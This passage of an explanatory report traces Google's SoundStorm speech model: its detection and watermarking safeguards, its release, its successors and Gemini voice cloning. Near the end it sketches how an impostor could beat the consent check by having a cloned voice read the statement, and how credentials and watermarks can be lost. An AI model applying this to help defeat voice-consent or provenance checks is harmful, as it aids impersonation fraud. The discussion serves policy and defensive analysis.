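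In *CodecFake+*, Chen, Du and colleagues (2025) extended this work to 31 codec models and 17 generators. They used codec-processed recordings as stand-ins for fakes because most codec-based generators are not public. They also found that generated clips were harder to detect when they sounded more natural.

Google's classifier did the opposite and treated codec-processed speech as real. King gives a reason to prefer this in the long run. Neural codecs may soon carry ordinary calls and online video, and a detector that relied on their traces would then flag genuine speech too.

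### How durable watermarks are

In 2023, Borsos and colleagues suggested exploring watermarking in future work, and Google has since used its SynthID watermark in products. A watermark makes detection easier because software can look for a known signal instead of relying on how the speech sounds.

Watermarks work very well on unaltered audio. The method in *CochlearMark* (2026) found between 97.5% and 100% of marked clips while wrongly flagging 1% of unmarked ones. Fewer watermarks survived under heavier compression. *Latent Audio Watermarking for Robustness to Neural Codec Resynthesis* (2026) describes a watermark that withstood most ordinary distortions but not every newer kind of processing.

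A watermark's durability depends heavily on the kinds of processing its developers prepared it for. *Cross-Codec Robustness in Speech Watermarking* (2026) found that training a watermark to survive one kind of processing did not protect it evenly against others. Detectors have a similar weakness with speech from generators they weren't trained on.

Watermarks also appear only in recordings from generators whose developers add them, so a recording without one isn't necessarily real. King considers the technology mature but finds it hard to know how widely companies have deployed it.

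### Did SoundStorm add to the risk?

Borsos and colleagues argue that SoundStorm was unlikely to add risks beyond those they had discussed for AudioLM and SPEAR-TTS. Both systems could already copy a voice from three seconds of speech. SoundStorm replaces one part of such a system, and the classifier detected its output about as well as AudioLM's. The kinds of misuse are the same, but the earlier discussions were brief and relied on the same classifier, including the test in which it reached only 82.5%.

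The argument also leaves out computing costs. The hundredfold speed-up applies only to generating the acoustic tokens, but the whole system still became about 25 times faster. The developers count the lower computing requirements as a benefit because they let more people do this research, but the same reduction would also make misuse cheaper.

Someone faking a single message from a company director can easily wait a minute, so SoundStorm's extra speed adds little. The speed matters more to someone who wants to produce thousands of messages, each in a different voice. SoundStorm's closer and steadier copies of a voice would help in both cases. The claim that it was unlikely to add risk therefore seems too strong.

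## Why was SoundStorm not released, and what became of the technology?

### The release record

In 2023 Google published a paper, a blog post and a page of audio samples on SoundStorm. It did not offer the code or the trained model for download and gave no reason in the paper or the blog post.

The nearest thing to a policy is at the end of the blog post's safety section, where Borsos and colleagues write that they plan to explore other ways of detecting synthetic speech, such as watermarking, so that "any potential product usage" follows Google's AI principles. This condition applies only to products and leaves open whether outside researchers might ever get the model, though it suggests that the team already had products in mind.

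Other developers were more direct at the time. In its January 2023 paper, the MusicLM team discussed the risk of misappropriating musicians' work, called for more research on such risks and said it had no plans to release models at that point. Microsoft's VALL-E paper, from the same month, names the same two kinds of misuse as the SoundStorm paper and suggests building a detector. Microsoft didn't release VALL-E either. It later described VALL-E 2, the 2024 version, as purely a research project, with no plans to put it in a product or widen public access.

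Google has explicitly cited safety as a reason for restricting a model's abilities in at least one other case. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini Omni Flash Model Card*, the model can change what people say in a video, but the company is restricting this ability while it works out how to offer it safely.

Safety is a plausible motive for SoundStorm too. In 2022 Google released Lyra V2, a speech codec based on SoundStream, but it did not release AudioLM or SPEAR-TTS, which can copy voices. A codec can't clone a voice by itself, so this pattern fits a worry about misuse, but it fits a commercial motive about as well, since a speech generator is worth more to competitors than a codec. The training data may also have been a factor, because releasing a dialogue model trained on conversations from an unnamed source might have invited legal claims. All of this is inference, and the 2023 publications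 don't settle it.

### What outsiders could build anyway

A developer who withholds a model may be withholding both its code and its weights. The code defines the network and the training procedure, and a competent programmer can often rewrite it from a detailed paper. The weights are the numbers the network learned during training, and training new ones requires finding the recordings and paying for the computing.

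The SoundStorm paper was detailed enough for others to reimplement the model. Phil Wang, a programmer known online as lucidrains, wrote an open-source version called soundstorm-pytorch. It doesn't include Google's weights, so users have to supply a codec, a source of semantic tokens and a collection of speech to train on. The Seoul group whose listening tests appear above trained a working copy on far less speech than Google had used.

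In April 2025, the start-up Nari Labs released Dia, a dialogue model, with its weights, so users could run it without training it themselves. Dia turns a script with speaker labels into a conversation, including laughs and coughs, and can copy a voice from a short recording. Nari Labs credits SoundStorm as one of its main inspirations. Dia borrows SoundStorm's idea more than its decoding method, because it generates audio autoregressively rather than in parallel.

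Google withheld SoundStorm's weights, including those of a dialogue version trained on more conversation than most outsiders could collect. This probably delayed public access to the technology. But two years later, anyone with a suitable graphics card could download and run a model that did much the same job, whose developers had learned from Google's paper.

Keeping the model private also hindered defenders. Outside researchers couldn't check the 98.5% detection result on Google's own output or find out how well the cloning worked for different accents. The CodecFake+ team had the same problem with other unreleased generators and had to use stand-ins. Researchers who wanted to benefit from SoundStorm's lower computing requirements also had to repeat the training.

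### From MusicLM to NotebookLM

Google first used SoundStorm for music. MusicLM used it to generate longer pieces efficiently, and Borsos and colleagues mention that Google had demonstrated this at I/O, its developer conference. I/O took place on 10 May 2023, six days before the SoundStorm paper appeared.

On the same day, Google invited people to sign up to try MusicLM, four months after its developers had written that they had no plans to release it. The invitation was consistent with that statement in a narrow sense, since users could type requests but couldn't download anything. Google can filter requests, mark the output and switch off the service if it runs the model itself, but not if the weights are on someone else's computer.

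In October 2024, Borsos and colleagues presented a new speech model that continued the work on dialogue. Its authors include five of SoundStorm's six. The model provides the voices for Audio Overviews, a feature of Google's research assistant NotebookLM in which two AI hosts discuss documents the user has uploaded. It also underlies Illuminate, an experimental service that generates discussions of research papers.

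| | SoundStorm's dialogue system (2023) | Successor (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Length of dialogue | 30 seconds | 2 minutes |
| Time to generate it | 2 seconds | Under 3 seconds |
| Speed compared with playback | 15 times faster | Over 40 times faster |
| Acoustic tokens | Many predicted in each pass | Generated autoregressively |
| Training speech | About 100,000 hours of dialogue | Hundreds of thousands of hours of speech, then a much smaller set of actors' conversations |

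The two systems ran on different generations of Google's chips, so their speeds aren't strictly comparable. Still, the successor's speed is surprising, because it went back to generating audio sequentially, the approach SoundStorm was designed to replace.

Autoregressive generation became fast enough mostly because of a new codec. At the settings used in SoundStorm's main experiments, two minutes of speech takes 72,000 acoustic tokens. The 2024 team built a codec that can run at 600 bits a second, a tenth of the earlier rate, and needs just over 5,000 tokens for the same two minutes, making the sequence about 14 times shorter. The team also used a Transformer designed for tokens arranged in levels.

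The new codec also seems to have replaced the semantic tokens. The first tokens in each frame carry the speech sounds and rhythm, and the last ones carry fine acoustic detail. Google therefore kept most of the SoundStorm team and the task of turning a script into a conversation, but not parallel decoding.

The training data also changed. After pretraining the model on general speech, the researchers fine-tuned it on unscripted conversations between voice actors, precisely labeled by speaker and with the "umm"s left in. This taught it to switch reliably between speakers and to produce only studio-quality sound. Google had arranged these recordings itself, which avoids some of the questions raised by the 2023 dialogue collection, but Borsos and colleagues don't name the source of the far larger pretraining set.

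Audio Overviews uses the dialogue technology without offering voice cloning. Users upload documents but cannot supply a voice to copy, and the hosts speak in voices that Google has chosen. Google also added its SynthID watermark to "non-transient" audio from these models, a term that presumably excludes live speech that nobody saves, such as a spoken conversation with an assistant.

### The dispute over a NotebookLM voice

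Even the use of fixed voices led to a dispute over copying. In 2026 David Greene, a radio host who used to present NPR's *Morning Edition*, sued Google over the male voice in Audio Overviews, which he says copies his own. Google replied that the voice belongs to a professional actor it had paid.

The two men could just sound alike. Even a strong resemblance can't show whether Greene's broadcasts were in the training data or whether anyone at Google tried to imitate him. Records of the actor's sessions and of the training data would be much better evidence on both points.

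Google's reply may also not be a complete legal defence. In a 1988 case, Ford's advertising agency had hired a singer to imitate Bette Midler after Midler turned the job down. A US appeals court ruled that deliberately imitating a widely known singer's distinctive voice to sell a product could be unlawful in California, even though the agency had paid the singer it recorded. By that reasoning, it matters whether Google meant to imitate Greene and how recognisable his voice is, as well as who was recorded.

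The safeguards that SoundStorm's developers proposed in 2023 would be little help in the case of NotebookLM. A classifier or a watermark can show that a clip is synthetic, which nobody disputes, but not whose voice the model has learned to imitate.

### Voice cloning as a Google product

Google eventually let customers clone voices, first through its cloud business. Google Cloud's Chirp 3 documentation describes Instant Custom Voice, which copies a voice from a recording of up to 10 seconds. The feature existed by 17 February 2026, the date of a thread about access to it on Google's developer forum. According to Slashdot's software directory, access was limited to approved customers for safety reasons, and customers had to apply through the sales team.

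A Chirp 3 customer has to submit a second recording in which the speaker claims ownership of the voice and agrees to let Google build a synthetic version. The speaker must read Google's exact wording, which is available in 30 language and regional versions. The service then returns the voice as a long string of text, called a voice cloning key, which the customer stores and sends back with each request. A project can create up to ten keys a minute, with no limit on the total.

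On 23 September 2026 Google added voice cloning to Gemini, its main family of models. Leland Rechis and Cowen announced two speech models, Gemini 3.8 Flash TTS and the cheaper Flash-Lite TTS (*Gemini 3.8 text-to-speech says hello*, 2026). Rechis had helped with the dialogue data for the 2024 model. The previous version, introduced in April, couldn't clone voices (Meshram and Gubin, *Gemini 3.1 Flash TTS*, 2026).

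Flash TTS needs a 30-second sample to clone a voice, ten times the length of SoundStorm's usual prompt. *Gemini 3.8 TTS can design voices from prompts and clone them* (Constantin, 2026) attributes cloning to Flash TTS alone, but Google's *Text-to-speech generation (TTS)* guide lists it for both Flash TTS and Flash-Lite, and recommends Flash-Lite for high-volume work. High-volume cloning would also suit mass fraud, so the checks made before a voice is cloned matter a lot.

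The main check is consent. The customer must supply a recording of the voice's owner agreeing to the copy, and according to Constantin, the system confirms that the speaker matches the voice sample before it creates the voice. This is the biggest change from 2023. A consent check can stop a clone from being made, whereas a classifier and a watermark work after the speech is generated. It should prevent the easiest kind of abuse, in which someone uploads a clip of a stranger from the internet.

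It is less clear that the consent check would stop a determined impostor. The check identifies people by voice, and fooling such systems is the first misuse the SoundStorm team warned about. Someone could clone the target's voice with a freely available model, have the clone read the consent statement and submit the recording. Google may screen for synthetic recordings, but detectors are bad at recognizing speech from unfamiliar generators. However, someone who already has a convincing clone has less reason to want Google's.

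Google also puts a SynthID watermark in every clip from its Gemini audio models, Constantin reports, much as SoundStorm's developers had proposed. Clips in cloned voices also carry content credentials that follow C2PA, an industry standard for digitally signed records of where a file came from and how it was made. The watermark is part of the sound, but the credentials are only attached to the file, so they are lost if a program saves the sound without them.

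Signed credentials can be lost in ordinary use. SoundStorm could generate a whole conversation in two copied voices at once, but a single Gemini request for a two-person dialogue works only with Google's ready-made voices. For conversations in cloned voices, Google tells developers to generate each turn separately and join the pieces, either by requesting raw audio or by removing the header from each file first. Raw audio can't store a signed record, so the finished conversation probably has no credentials unless the developer adds new ones. The watermark should survive, though the same models can output the 8-bit formats that telephone networks use, and watermarks tend to degrade under heavy compression.

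According to the guide, a project can store up to 200 custom voices, and Google deletes any that go unused for a year. Developers can instead choose a temporary key, which expires after seven days. Chirp 3's guide gives no expiry date for its keys. These limits reduce the number of forgotten clones, but they do little to stop a fraudster, who may need a voice for only a few hours.

Loupia (2026) reports in *Gemini 3.8* that Google has excluded Europe from the new cloning feature. Google lists the EU and London among the regions where its older Chirp 3 service runs, and that service accepts consent statements in German, French, Italian, Dutch and Polish. The exclusion therefore seems to apply to the new Gemini feature rather than to all of Google's voice cloning.
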